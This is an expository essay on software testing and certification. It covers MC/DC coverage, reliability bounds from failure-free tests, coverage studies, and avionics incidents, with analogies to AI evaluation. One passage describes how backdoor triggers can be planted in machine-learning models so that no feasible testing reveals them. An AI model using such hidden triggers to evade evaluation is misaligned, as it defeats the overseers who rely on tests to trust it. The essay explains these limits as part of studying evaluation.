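Coverage tools usually insert probes, small additions to the program that record each statement or condition as it runs. The developer therefore measures a slightly different program from the one that will fly. Probes take up memory and time, and can change how the compiler arranges the surrounding code. Hayhurst and colleagues describe an expression that calls two functions and works only if the compiler calls them in a particular order. Adding probes could reverse that order and break the expression. Developers usually guard against such effects by running the same tests with and without the probes and comparing the results.

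Hardware monitors don't change the program, but they can count code as covered when it never ran. They generally record the instructions that the processor fetches, and a modern processor may fetch instructions it never executes. Some tools can also handle only a limited number of conditions, and may skip a very long expression. An engineer who doesn't know this could take a clean report as evidence about code that the tool never examined.

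The developer must also decide whether to measure coverage of the source code or of the object code that the compiler produces. The results can differ. Hayhurst and colleagues cite the testing author Boris Beizer's estimate that tests which run every source statement in logic-heavy code might run 75 percent or less of the object code. DO-178B permits measurement on the source code at Levels A to C. A developer may measure the object code instead, but must show that the result is equivalent.

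Many compilers turn a decision into a series of jumps, with one check for each condition, and the processor stops checking once the result is determined. Chilenski and Kurtz (2007) showed in *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report* that tests which send every jump both ways do not always achieve MC/DC, so covering the jumps is not enough to show equivalence.

The reverser illustrates their result. In the original line, the processor checks the lever first and reaches test_mode only if the lever is true and on_ground is false. Sending the jump on test_mode both ways requires the missing test. If the programmer had instead put the lever last, as in "(on_ground or test_mode) and lever", three tests would send every jump both ways.

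| Lever | On ground | Test mode | Required | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | false | stay stowed | stay stowed |
| true | true | false | deploy | deploy |
| false | false | true | stay stowed | stay stowed |

All three tests pass, and together they take every branch of the object code in both directions. But test_mode is on only when the lever is false, so it never affects the outcome and the fault stays hidden. An engineer measuring MC/DC on the source code would notice this gap in the tests.

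Measuring coverage on the source code can also miss code that the compiler adds. In object-oriented languages, which organise programs around bundles of data and the operations on them, the compiler may generate code to set up each object and clean up after it. Chilenski and Kurtz found that coverage of some features of these languages needs to be measured on the source, some on the object code, and some on both. A developer could instead measure only the object code and trace it back to the source. They noted that this would require tracing at Levels B and C, although DO-178B required it only at Level A.

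### Errors that survive full coverage

Suppose it is safe to open the reverser only when the engine is at idle, but nobody wrote that requirement down. The team removes test_mode, and the program now deploys the reverser exactly when the lever and on_ground are both true. The four tests pass, every listed requirement has a test, and coverage reaches 100 percent by every measure in the table, but the reverser will still open at full power.

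Chilenski and Kurtz point out that requirements coverage analysis generally finds functions missing from the program, and structural coverage analysis generally finds functions missing from the requirements. The idle check is missing from both the program and the requirements, so neither analysis detects the omission.

Tests that satisfy MC/DC can also miss a wrong number in the code. In their tutorial, Hayhurst and colleagues consider a requirement to check whether a value is at most 5000. Tests at −30,000 and 30,000 make the comparison true and false, which is enough for MC/DC, but they would also pass if the programmer had typed 500. To catch such errors, they recommend testing at the limit and slightly to either side. Chilenski proposed adding a similar rule to MC/DC because about 32 percent of the conditions in his avionics sample involved such a comparison, but he did not examine whether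 the benefit would justify the extra tests.

Unlike a comparison, a lookup table may involve no decision that would draw the tester's attention. Suppose a program limits reverse thrust according to airspeed and reads the limit from a list of 200 numbers. One statement fetches the entry, with no decision involved. A single test at one speed runs that statement and gives it full coverage, but leaves 199 entries unread.

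If somebody typed 85 instead of 58 in one of those entries, the coverage figures would be the same as for a correct table. The behaviour depends on the data rather than the branches, as does nearly all of a neural network's behaviour. To find the mistake, somebody has to test at the affected speed or compare each entry with the figures the engine's designers supplied.

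## What mathematics says about testing from outside

A tester who sees only a program's outputs can still learn something from passed tests. If the inputs are a random sample of those the program will receive in use, a run without failures puts an upper limit on how often the program fails, and a longer run lowers that limit.

### The bound from a clean run

Let p be the chance that the program fails on a randomly drawn input. If the draws are independent, the program passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To be 95 percent confident that p is below some value, the tester finds the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5 percent chance of happening:

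(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is almost exactly e^(−np). So np is about ln 20, which is 3.0, and

p ≈ 3/n.

A thousand clean tests therefore support the claim that the program fails on fewer than about 3 inputs in 1,000. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 100 is 4.6. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of software that acts only on demand, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. If it handles 4,602 demands without failing, an assessor can be 99 percent confident that it fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000.

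This derivation does not depend on what is inside the program, so any two programs that each pass 4,602 tests without a failure get the same bound. To that extent, claim (b), that equal test results justify equal confidence, is true. But the bound is far too weak for the failure rates that matter in an airliner.

Regulators usually express "extremely improbable" as about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, although Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that the figure excludes software faults. If a program fails at a constant rate λ, its chance of running T hours without failure is e^(−λT). At one failure per billion hours, that chance falls to 1 percent when T reaches about 4.6 billion hours, or some 525,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still take 525 years to accumulate those hours.

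The target is reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini report that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA Langley asked how long testers would have to wait to see one failure. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10 billion hours. The expected wait is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They added that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies.

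They also examined ways around the problem. One is to fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate, and extrapolate. They tried this with data from six programs. For the first, the extrapolated rate reached the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. This uses some knowledge of the system's structure, so it goes beyond pure outside testing. If the versions fail independently, engineers can multiply their small failure probabilities to get a much smaller one. But they also need evidence that the failures are independent. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, far more often than they would if their failures were independent. A team would probably not see a joint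 failure in 100 years of testing.

Reliability is much easier to demonstrate for software that acts rarely and that testers can run quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that about 16 months of testing could show that a system with one input a day meets the same target, if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. A flight control system takes in ten or more inputs every second, and little can be done to slow it down.

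### What a clean past promises

Littlewood and Strigini instead ask how likely a program is to run for another t hours without failing, given that it has already run for t₀ hours without failing.

They answered it with Bayesian inference, in which an observer states how likely each possible failure rate seems beforehand (the prior) and then revises those odds in the light of the evidence. They first took an observer who knows nothing and treats all failure rates as equally likely. For this observer, the chance of another t hours without failure is

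t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has about a 99 percent chance of running ten more hours without one, a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000, and a 10 percent chance of running another 9,000. The observer must already have seen a billion failure-free hours to expect a 50 percent chance of another billion.

Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that nobody is quite this ignorant, so they also worked backwards from the confidence an observer wants after a test to the belief the observer must have held before it. Suppose an observer wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours, but can test it for only a thousand. In one of their examples, the observer must already believe that the program has a 46 percent chance of surviving the million hours. A thousand hours without failure raises that chance only to 50 percent.

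### Four assumptions

These figures all hold only if the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that engineers had no way to test it in one environment and predict its reliability in another. In behavioural evaluation of AI, prompts written by hand or taken from an exam aren't a sample of what users will send, so even a perfect score gives no bound of this kind, however many prompts there are.

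The tests must also be independent. Ten altitude readings from one second of one descent are nearly the same reading, and a program that handles the first will probably handle the other nine. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to "dangerously optimistic reliability claims".

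The software must stay the same, because a repair might remove one fault and add a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite an earlier proof that keeping the failure on the record and assuming the repair achieved nothing is more cautious than counting from zero again after each repair. Under a prior that treats every failure probability as equally likely, one failure raises the number of demands in their example from 4,602 to 9,229.

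Finally, somebody has to recognise a failure when it happens, and this has become more of a limit as computers have become faster. Littlewood and Strigini revisited their paper 20 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They write that engineers can now simulate very long tests cheaply. The doubt is then whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

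### Rare triggers

Suppose one input in a billion carries the maintenance signal that triggers the altitude warning's forgotten laboratory routine, and a tester runs 10,000 tests drawn from ordinary use. The chance that at least one of them contains this trigger is

1 − (1 − 10^−9)^10,000 ≈ 10^−5,

or about 1 in 100,000. Otherwise the routine stays hidden. The 3/n bound is still correct. It claims only that the program fails on fewer than 3 inputs in 10,000, and this trigger is 300,000 times rarer than that.

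A program that takes in ten inputs a second gets through a billion in about 28,000 hours. If a one-in-a-billion trigger turned up at random, 1,000 aircraft in the air together would meet it about once every 28 hours. If somebody knows the trigger and wants to use it, its frequency in ordinary use no longer matters.

In machine learning, more tests may not help either. A malicious developer can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's answers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, such a backdoor can be built so that no feasible number of queries will reveal it, and that for some kinds of model it stays undetectable even to someone with the weights and the training data. The theorem therefore also limits what evaluators can expect from inside access. A 2025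 paper by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, cited in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), studies how to remove a backdoor without detecting it first.

### Modest claims, and how to strengthen them

Statistical testing works well for modest claims. If each test takes one second, 4,602 tests take less than an hour and a half. A failure probability of 1 in 1,000 is good enough for some protection systems, and nuclear regulators have accepted statistical testing as evidence for claims of that size. The limit on what tests can show depends on the system and on how much testing somebody can pay for. Littlewood and Strigini deny having set a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands, though readers have often credited them with one.

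An assessor who already knows something about the program can also claim more from the same tests. But few experts can honestly say how likely every possible failure rate is. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two such judgements. It then uses whichever prior consistent with those judgements gives the most pessimistic answer.

Bishop and colleagues imagine an expert who is 99 percent confident that a system fails on no more than 5 demands in 10,000, and who states no other beliefs about it. Before any testing, the worst case consistent with this is a 99 percent chance that the system fails on exactly 5 demands in 10,000 and a 1 percent chance that it fails on every demand. The chance of failure on the next demand is then about 1 percent, nearly all of it from the expert's doubt.

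Testing quickly reduces that doubt, since a system that always fails can't pass even one test. After 50 tests without a failure, the worst case is about 6 failures in 10,000. More testing can never bring it below 5 in 10,000, because the expert has given no reason to think the system is any better than that. The worst case can go lower if the expert also sees some chance that the system has no faults at all.

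The table gives the chance of failure on the next demand, in failures per 10,000 demands. The second column is for an assessor who knows nothing and treats every failure probability as equally likely, so the chance is 1/(n + 2) after n tests without a failure. The other columns give Bishop and colleagues' worst cases.

| Clean tests | Assessor knows nothing | Expert is 99% confident of 5 in 10,000 or better | Same expert, with a 10% chance of no faults | Same expert, with a 90% chance of no faults |
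|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 105 | 104 | 100 |
| 50 | 192 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 98 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 0.3 |

After the same 1,000 failure-free tests, the assessor who knows nothing expects failures about 30 times as often as the best-informed expert does in the worst case.

*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) shows how the chance that software has no faults affects long-term predictions of its reliability. Suppose a car maker's fleet has run for a year without a failure of some critical software. For Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer, the chance of another year without a failure is 50 percent. If the assessor had good reason beforehand to give the software a 50 percent chance of having no faults, the chance of another year without a failure is above 80 percent in the worst case, and it rises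 above 95 percent if the assessor had good reason to start from 90 percent.

Strigini and Povyakalo apply this to aircraft as well. A 90 percent chance that avionics software has no catastrophic faults would be enough for nobody to expect a catastrophic failure in the life of the fleet. But most people would object if the remaining 10 percent chance could mean software that fails on one flight in a hundred. So they would also require evidence that the software fails rarely even if it does have faults. That evidence wouldn't have to show a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours, and years of safe flying would keep adding to it.

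Salako and Muhammad calculate how much more testing a cautious assessor needs. An assessor who starts with a uniform prior, treating every failure probability as equally likely, needs 4,602 demands without failure to be 99 percent sure that the next 46 will also be free of failure. One who commits to only a few facts about that prior, and assumes the worst about the rest, needs roughly 39,000 to 47,000. The researchers also note that for ultra-high reliability, the method still requires prior judgements strong enough to supply much of the confidence.

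### Where the prior knowledge comes from

An expert has to assign the 90 percent chance of no faults before the tests start, so it can't come from the test results. Bishop and colleagues suggest that someone might argue for it from the system's very simple job, its deliberately simple design, and formal verification of parts of it. Salako and Muhammad's examples of supporting evidence include detailed analysis of blocks of code and the quality of the development process. All of this evidence is about how the program works or how people built it.

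So the stronger claim depends on the implementation. If two systems have passed the same 1,000 tests, but engineers have analysed only the first and found it simple enough to be free of faults, the assessor has good reason to trust the first more. The assessor would lose that reason on learning that an implementation nobody understood had replaced the original, even if the replacement passed every test too.

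Some prior knowledge seems to come from outside the software, such as a company's long record of reliable products or the same software having run well elsewhere. But a company's record supports its next product only if that product resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between programs. Outputs alone can't show whether two programs are similar in the ways that matter. Experience with the same software elsewhere is better evidence, but like product service history under DO-178C, it depends on knowing which code was running.

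Looking inside a system may not deliver the confidence that testing can't. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini were scathing about the aviation rules. They took them to mean that because nobody could prove the very low failure probability, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". Prior assessments can also be badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples.

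Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) gave a more sympathetic account of the rules in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*. They proposed that following a software standard gives an assessor some confidence that a program has no faults, and that this confidence supports a conservative prediction of failure-free operation. The argument requires a numerical estimate of how much confidence a standard justifies, and they proposed experiments to test the theory. Data for such an estimate were scarce. Littlewood and Strigini had complained in 2011 that there was little hard evidence that recommended practices work, and that nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

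## What experiments on ordinary programs found

For years, people argued about MC/DC with very little data. Critics in the aviation industry said it cost a great deal and found few errors, but companies had good reasons not to publish the details of their own testing. Dupuy and Leveson (2000) published one case in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite*. They tested the software that kept HETE-2 pointing the right way. MIT was building the small scientific satellite for NASA to study gamma-ray bursts.

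That program has about 6,000 lines of C, and if it fails, the satellite could be lost. It has ten modes. Seven take the satellite from tumbling after release to a steady position with its four solar paddles open, two alternate between the day and night sides of the orbit, and one is a backup for commands from the ground. If a reading drifts past its limit, the program switches to the mode that best corrects it, so the switching logic has many paths.

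Dupuy and Leveson began with black-box tests based on the specification. A simulator supplied the direction of the sun and the magnetic field, and calculated how the satellite would respond to each command. These tests found many errors. For example, one threshold was a thousand times too large, and the program applied a required delay when one reading triggered a mode change but not when another did. Dupuy and Leveson then measured MC/DC coverage and added tests to fill the gaps.

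### The solar paddles

A satellite is harder to turn with its paddles out, much as a skater spins more slowly with arms extended. The program therefore stored two inertia matrices, sets of numbers that describe how the satellite resists turning, and chose between them roughly like this:

`if paddles_deployed == 1 then use I_deployed else use I_stowed`

In an early version, the variable was 0 when the paddles were stowed and 1 when they were open. The developers later gave each paddle its own bit to monitor them separately, so the variable held 15 when all four were open. They did not update every line that used the variable. This line still checked for a 1, so the program kept using the matrix for stowed paddles after they opened.

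The black-box simulations included this mistake, but nobody noticed because the two matrices are similar and the effect on the satellite's motion was too small to see. The coverage results, however, showed that the condition was never true. The testers could not make it true either, which led them to the outdated notation.

The same variable blocked the switching logic's path from mode 2 to mode 8, which the satellite should have taken when the cameras were tracking and the paddles were open. The specification did not include that path, so no black-box test covered it.

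A tester who could predict the satellite's motion precisely enough could have caught the matrix error from the outputs alone. But nobody had a reason to check the outputs that closely until they saw the coverage record.

### Why the tests had missed things, and what it cost to find out

Dupuy and Leveson traced the gaps to four causes. The testers had forgotten some cases, such as the satellite entering mode 6 with its paddles already open. Some logic, such as the code that switches to a backup magnetometer, was complicated enough to need tailored tests. That code never ran because the main magnetometer never failed in simulation. The specification left out some features, including checks for corrupted sensor data and for a clock that jumps backwards. Some errors, like the wrong matrix, had effects too small to notice.

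Most of the unexecuted code handled errors, so ordinary operation would not run it. Most of the new tests showed that this code was correct, but a few exposed problems. An invalid magnetometer value crashed the program. When one sun sensor reported an error, the program discarded the data from all of them, which made sense for a brief interruption but not for a permanent failure. The team also found and removed unreachable code.

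Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40 percent of the total testing time. The share could be larger on other projects, because here the specification for mode switching happened to follow the structure of the code closely, so tests based on the specification already covered much of the code. MC/DC was not much harder to achieve than decision coverage, since only 11 percent of the decisions combined several conditions.

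The evidence for using MC/DC over less strict measures is weaker than the evidence for measuring coverage at all. Only one problem was found specifically because of MC/DC, and it would have caused no damage. The paddle error was more serious, but decision coverage would also have exposed it. Dupuy and Leveson argue that decision coverage would have done so only by luck, because the expression happened to contain an "or" where a similar one contained an "and".

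The study also covered only one program. The testers ran it on a Unix system instead of the satellite's own processor, so they could not have found errors introduced by that processor's compiler. A more serious limitation is that nobody spent the same extra hours on more black-box testing for comparison. Extra testing of any kind tends to find extra errors, so a case study like this one cannot separate the benefit of coverage from the benefit of more work.

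### Does higher coverage mean better tests?

To make that separation, researchers need many sets of tests and many known faults. They usually create the faults by making mutants, which are copies of a program that each have one small deliberate change, such as "less than" replaced by "less than or equal to". A set of tests detects a mutant if at least one test fails on it.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), Inozemtseva and Holmes studied five Java programs of roughly 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 random sets from the developers' own tests, in fixed sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests. They measured the rank correlation between each set's coverage and the share of mutants it detected. This correlation is 1 when both measures rank the sets in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

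When the researchers ignored the size of the test sets, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was between 0.79 and 0.95. But bigger sets have more coverage and more chances to catch a fault. When the researchers compared only sets of the same size, the correlation for one program, Joda Time, fell from at least 0.80 to essentially zero. For another, Apache POI, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than statement coverage did. The researchers concluded that the MC/DC requirement "may increase expenses without necessarily increasing quality".

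That conclusion goes further than their data. They used a related measure that requires every combination of conditions, not MC/DC itself. Their test sets also fell far short of full coverage. Even the developers' full collections of tests reached only 17 to 82 percent decision coverage, whereas a Level A developer must achieve full decision coverage and MC/DC, or account for the gaps. Some earlier studies had found that the benefit appears only at very high coverage.

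The results also depend on how the tests were scored. The correlations were generally lowest when the score counted only mutants in code the tests had run. That score measures how thoroughly the tests examined the code they reached, but it gives no credit for reaching more code, which is a large part of the reason for measuring coverage. When the score was simply the number of mutants detected, the correlation was generally still moderate.

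At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues reported nearly the opposite. Across 250 Java projects, statement coverage correlated strongly with mutant detection, and the number of tests added nothing to the prediction. Six years later, Gopinath and Holmes joined six other researchers to work out why such studies disagreed. They concluded in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen et al., 2020) that holding test set size fixed is a poor way to settle the matter.

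Part of their objection is that coverage and size normally rise together, because a developer who sees an untested feature writes a test for it. Holding size fixed removes much of the variation in coverage that the study was supposed to examine, so the remaining correlation is bound to look weaker. Developers also don't set out to write 30 tests chosen at random.

They also point to a statistical trap in studies that ask whether a set of tests detects one particular fault. Suppose a fraction p of the sets detects it. If the coverage scores follow a normal distribution, the ordinary correlation between score and detection cannot exceed

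r_max = e^(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p)),

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. The maximum is about 0.8 when half the sets detect the fault, and it falls as p moves towards 0 or 1. For one real fault, 23 of the 6,068 available tests would detect it. A random tenth of the tests misses all 23 with a probability of about 0.9^23, or 9 percent, so 91 percent of such sets detect the fault and the correlation cannot exceed 0.56. A perfect relationship would look like a middling one.

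This trap does not directly explain Inozemtseva and Holmes's result, because they measured the share of many mutants that a test suite detected rather than whether it detected one particular fault. The objection about size does apply to their result.

Chen and colleagues then used 231 real faults in Java programs to compare ways of choosing tests. One method drew tests at random from those the developers had written and kept a test only if it increased coverage. On average, the resulting sets were more likely to detect the fault than purely random sets of the same size. So choosing tests by coverage can help detect faults even when the number of tests stays the same, at least when people wrote the tests.

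### Letting a machine reach the number

If coverage is required, somebody will automate writing the tests to achieve it. Gay, Staats and colleagues (2015) studied the effects of this in *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*. They generated tests with a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible behaviours for one that breaks a stated rule. To cover a condition, they set the rule that the condition never occurs, then used the sequence of inputs that broke the rule as a test.

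The researchers tried this on four parts of real avionics systems from Rockwell Collins, a NASA model of a space shuttle docking, and two parts of a medical infusion pump. They planted 250 faults in each and compared the generated tests with random ones of the same total length. The table gives the median share of faults that the tests detected by checking outputs.

| System | Tests generated for MC/DC | Random tests, same size |
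|---|---|---|
| Cockpit display, part 1 | 18.6% | 36.0% |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 79.8% | 86.0% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 59.3% | 78.2% |
| Flight guidance, lateral | 79.8% | 93.4% |
| Shuttle docking | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| Infusion pump, delivery | 31.6% | 11.3% |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 40.5% | 14.6% |

On all four avionics systems, random tests found more errors than tests that a model checker generated to satisfy aviation's strictest coverage measure. The model checker tends to produce the shortest test that meets the requirement, with most inputs left at zero or false. Such a test can show that a condition affects the result of one expression, even if another part of the program stops that effect from reaching an output. The random tests ran for up to ten steps and varied all the inputs, which gave errors more chances to reach an output.

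The other three systems do much of their work only after a specific sequence of events. Random tests rarely produced that sequence, but the model checker could compute it. Even on these systems, the tests it generated missed more than half the faults.

The infusion pump also came with real faults from an earlier version. On the delivery software, only 1.8 percent of the MC/DC tests failed when they checked outputs, compared with 27.3 percent of the random ones. Many of these faults were omissions, and no coverage measure can detect missing code. For example, the pump could begin an infusion with an empty drug reservoir, and it had no way to handle simultaneous requests to start and cancel.

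The researchers also tried a stricter measure, observable MC/DC, which requires each condition's effect to reach a value that the tester checks. On the first cockpit display system, detection rose from 18.6 to 90.5 percent. Much of the increase came from having more tests, since random test sets of the new size detected 83.5 percent. But the generated tests now did better than random ones, both on this system and on planted faults in the other six. On the real faults in the pump's alarms, however, they did much worse than random tests, so satisfying even this measure doesn't guarantee that tests will be effective.

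### One function, two programs

A programmer can also make MC/DC easier to achieve without changing what the program does. The thrust reverser's faulty line combined three conditions, and any MC/DC set for it had to include the one case where the reverser opened in the air. Suppose the programmer splits the line in two:

`allowed = on_ground or test_mode`

`if lever and allowed then deploy`

The reverser behaves as it did before, and the code still contains test_mode, which should not be there. But the two lines are now separate decisions, and four tests achieve MC/DC on both.

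| On ground | Test mode | Lever | Required | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | false | stay stowed | stay stowed |
| false | true | false | stay stowed | stay stowed |
| false | false | true | stay stowed | stay stowed |
| true | true | true | deploy | deploy |

All four tests pass. The first three show that on_ground and test_mode can each change the value of "allowed". It no longer matters that the lever was off and the change did not affect the reverser.

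In *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2016) used an example of the same form and measured how much this matters on the same four avionics systems. They wrote two versions of each system that give identical outputs for every input. The split version uses simple expressions and stores many intermediate results, most of which the combined version folds into longer expressions. They generated tests to achieve as much MC/DC as each version allowed, then planted faults in both.

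| System | Tests needed, split → combined | Faults detected from outputs, split → combined | Coverage of the combined version by the split version's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit display, part 1 | 27 → 450 | 1.5% → 67.8% | 13% |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 69 → 250 | 85.0% → 88.8% | 53% |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 68 → 334 | 51.2% → 85.6% | 32% |
| Flight guidance, lateral | 28 → 63 | 61.0% → 74.9% | 68% |

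In the top row, a set of 27 tests achieved full MC/DC on the split version but detected fewer than 2 percent of the faults. Some of the difference comes from the number of tests, so the researchers cut the combined version's tests down to 27 as well. Those tests still detected 25 percent of the faults when run on the split version. The gap is probably wider with the model checker's minimal tests than it would be with tests people had written from requirements, but its direction was the same in all four systems.

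The ranking reversed when the tests also checked every internal variable against its correct value. On the split version of the first display system, the same tests detected 1.5 percent of the faults when checking 7 outputs and 72.3 percent when checking all 576 variables. The tests had triggered most of the faults, but the effects usually did not reach the outputs. These faults were not harmless, since each could cause a visible failure under some input.

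Few developers could test this way routinely, because they would have to specify the correct value of hundreds of variables at every step, and the aircraft's hardware might not let them observe those variables. Still, the result isolates the value of observing internal variables better than the coverage studies do, because the program and inputs stayed the same and only the observations changed.

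These experiments illustrate how test adequacy depends on the implementation. One set of tests covers all of the split version but only 13 percent of the combined one. A tester who saw only inputs and outputs could not tell the two versions apart, and would have to judge the tests equally good for both. The difference in coverage would not matter if both versions were correct, but the tester does not know that they are, and the way a program is written affects both the mistakes it is likely to contain and the inputs that would reveal them. This counts against claim (b), that passing the same tests justifies the same confidence whatever is inside.

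A sceptic could take the same figures as evidence against MC/DC. The same 27 tests score 13 percent on one version of a program and 100 percent on another that stores hundreds more intermediate results, so the score partly reflects programming style. Gay and colleagues share some of this worry, noting that developers have a financial incentive to split their expressions and that common modelling tools measure MC/DC in the weakest way, one logical operator at a time. They recommend measuring it on a version of the program with its expressions combined, regardless of which version the developer intends to ship.

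### Coverage as a gap-finder and as a target

The HETE-2 result and the results for generated tests seem to contradict each other because the testers used coverage for different purposes. Dupuy and Leveson wrote their first tests from a specification, measured what those tests had missed, and investigated the gaps. The model checker started from the coverage goal and generated tests that did only the minimum needed to meet it.

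Low coverage is also clearer evidence than high coverage, since code that ran during testing can still contain a mistake. Inozemtseva and Holmes likewise doubt that coverage is a good measure of quality, but they recommend it for finding parts of a program that need more testing.

In their 2015 study, Gay and colleagues tested a version of this by generating random tests and keeping only those that added to coverage. On the vertical flight guidance system, the tests kept for MC/DC detected 81.9 percent of the faults, compared with 76.6 percent for random sets of equal size. The other avionics systems showed smaller gains, one of them too small to distinguish from chance. The docking and pump systems showed little or no benefit, because the random tests had never reached much of their code. Gay and colleagues note that Chilenski and Miller, who developed MC/DC, advised using it to supplement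 other testing, not as a target.

Using coverage to discard tests is riskier. When Chen and colleagues cut the developers' tests down to a smaller set with the same coverage, the chance of detecting the real fault fell substantially. The discarded tests ran only code that the remaining tests also ran, but some ran it in a way that exposed the fault. A team that trims its tests this way can therefore catch fewer faults even though its reported coverage is unchanged.

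Under the avionics rule, only tests based on requirements count towards coverage, so the measure is used to find gaps. The rule depends on how people obtain the tests, which cannot be determined from the final percentage. Gay observes in *To Call, or Not to Call* that people and automatic generators produce very different tests even when both aim for branch coverage. Generators tend to gain coverage quickly through calls from one part of a program to another, and a branch reached that way counts the same as one that somebody tested directly. To learn which kind of coverage a developer has achieved, an auditor must look at the tests and the requirements behind them.

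## Accidents, service history and the rules of other industries

Laboratory experiments show how many known faults a set of tests detects. Aircraft in service provide a different kind of evidence, because when something goes wrong, investigators publish detailed reports that usually identify the kind of mistake responsible.

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, reviewed this record in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011). He found that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error, although software had contributed to one accident with serious injuries and several lesser incidents. He wrote that essentially all of these failures came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. Daniels reported in *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014) that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that investigators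 had not attributed the loss of any airliner carrying passengers to a software failure. Daniels, who then worked for Romanski's firm Verocel, found this "comforting and surprising".

### Accidents in which the software met its requirements

Daniels's main example is a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. Its software, much like that of the imagined reverser, kept the thrust reversers closed until the aircraft met the designers' definition of being on the ground. The aircraft landed on one main wheel in a crosswind, on a wet runway, and did not meet that definition for several seconds. The software carried out its requirement correctly, so tests derived from that requirement would have passed, and they could have achieved full coverage by every measure.

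Malaysia Airlines flight 124 is harder to classify. In August 2005, its Boeing 777 was climbing away from Perth when it pitched up without a command from the crew, rose to about 41,000 feet and slowed from 270 to 158 knots. The display indicated that the aircraft was nearly too fast and nearly too slow at the same time. The captain disconnected the autopilot, and the crew landed back at Perth.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, in *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), traced the upset to a unit that uses six accelerometers to measure the aircraft's motion. The fifth accelerometer had failed in June 2001 and started giving high readings, so the software stopped using it. But the software did not check its record of failed parts when it restarted after a power shutdown. When the sixth accelerometer failed four years later, the software excluded it and started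 using the fifth again.

The error was present in every version of the software. Other functions happened to suppress it in one version, until a revision in December 1998 exposed it again. The manufacturers had tested the unit against its original requirements, but those did not include this sequence of a failure, a restart and a second failure, so nobody tested it. Coverage analysis could easily have missed the error too, because tests can run every statement and decision without running them in this order, and coverage cannot reveal a missing check.

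The bureau called the fault a "latent software error" in an algorithm, which is hard to reconcile with Rushby's statement that programming errors caused none of these failures. The bureau also found that luck had limited the damage. A function in the flight control computer compared the unit's readings with those of a backup and reduced the pitching. Boeing had kept this function even though its earlier analysis had concluded that such bad readings could not occur and that the function was no longer needed.

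The consequences were worse three years later on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330. The aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three data units began sending brief false values, or spikes. Two minutes later the flight control computers pitched the nose down hard enough to throw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously.

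The computers used three separate measurements of angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains that they normally averaged the first two. If either of these differed sharply from the other two measurements, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked very well for a single spike, but not for spikes 1.2 seconds apart. A test with one spike would run the code that holds the remembered value, and a test with normal readings would run the code that takes the average. Tests could therefore cover both branches without including two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

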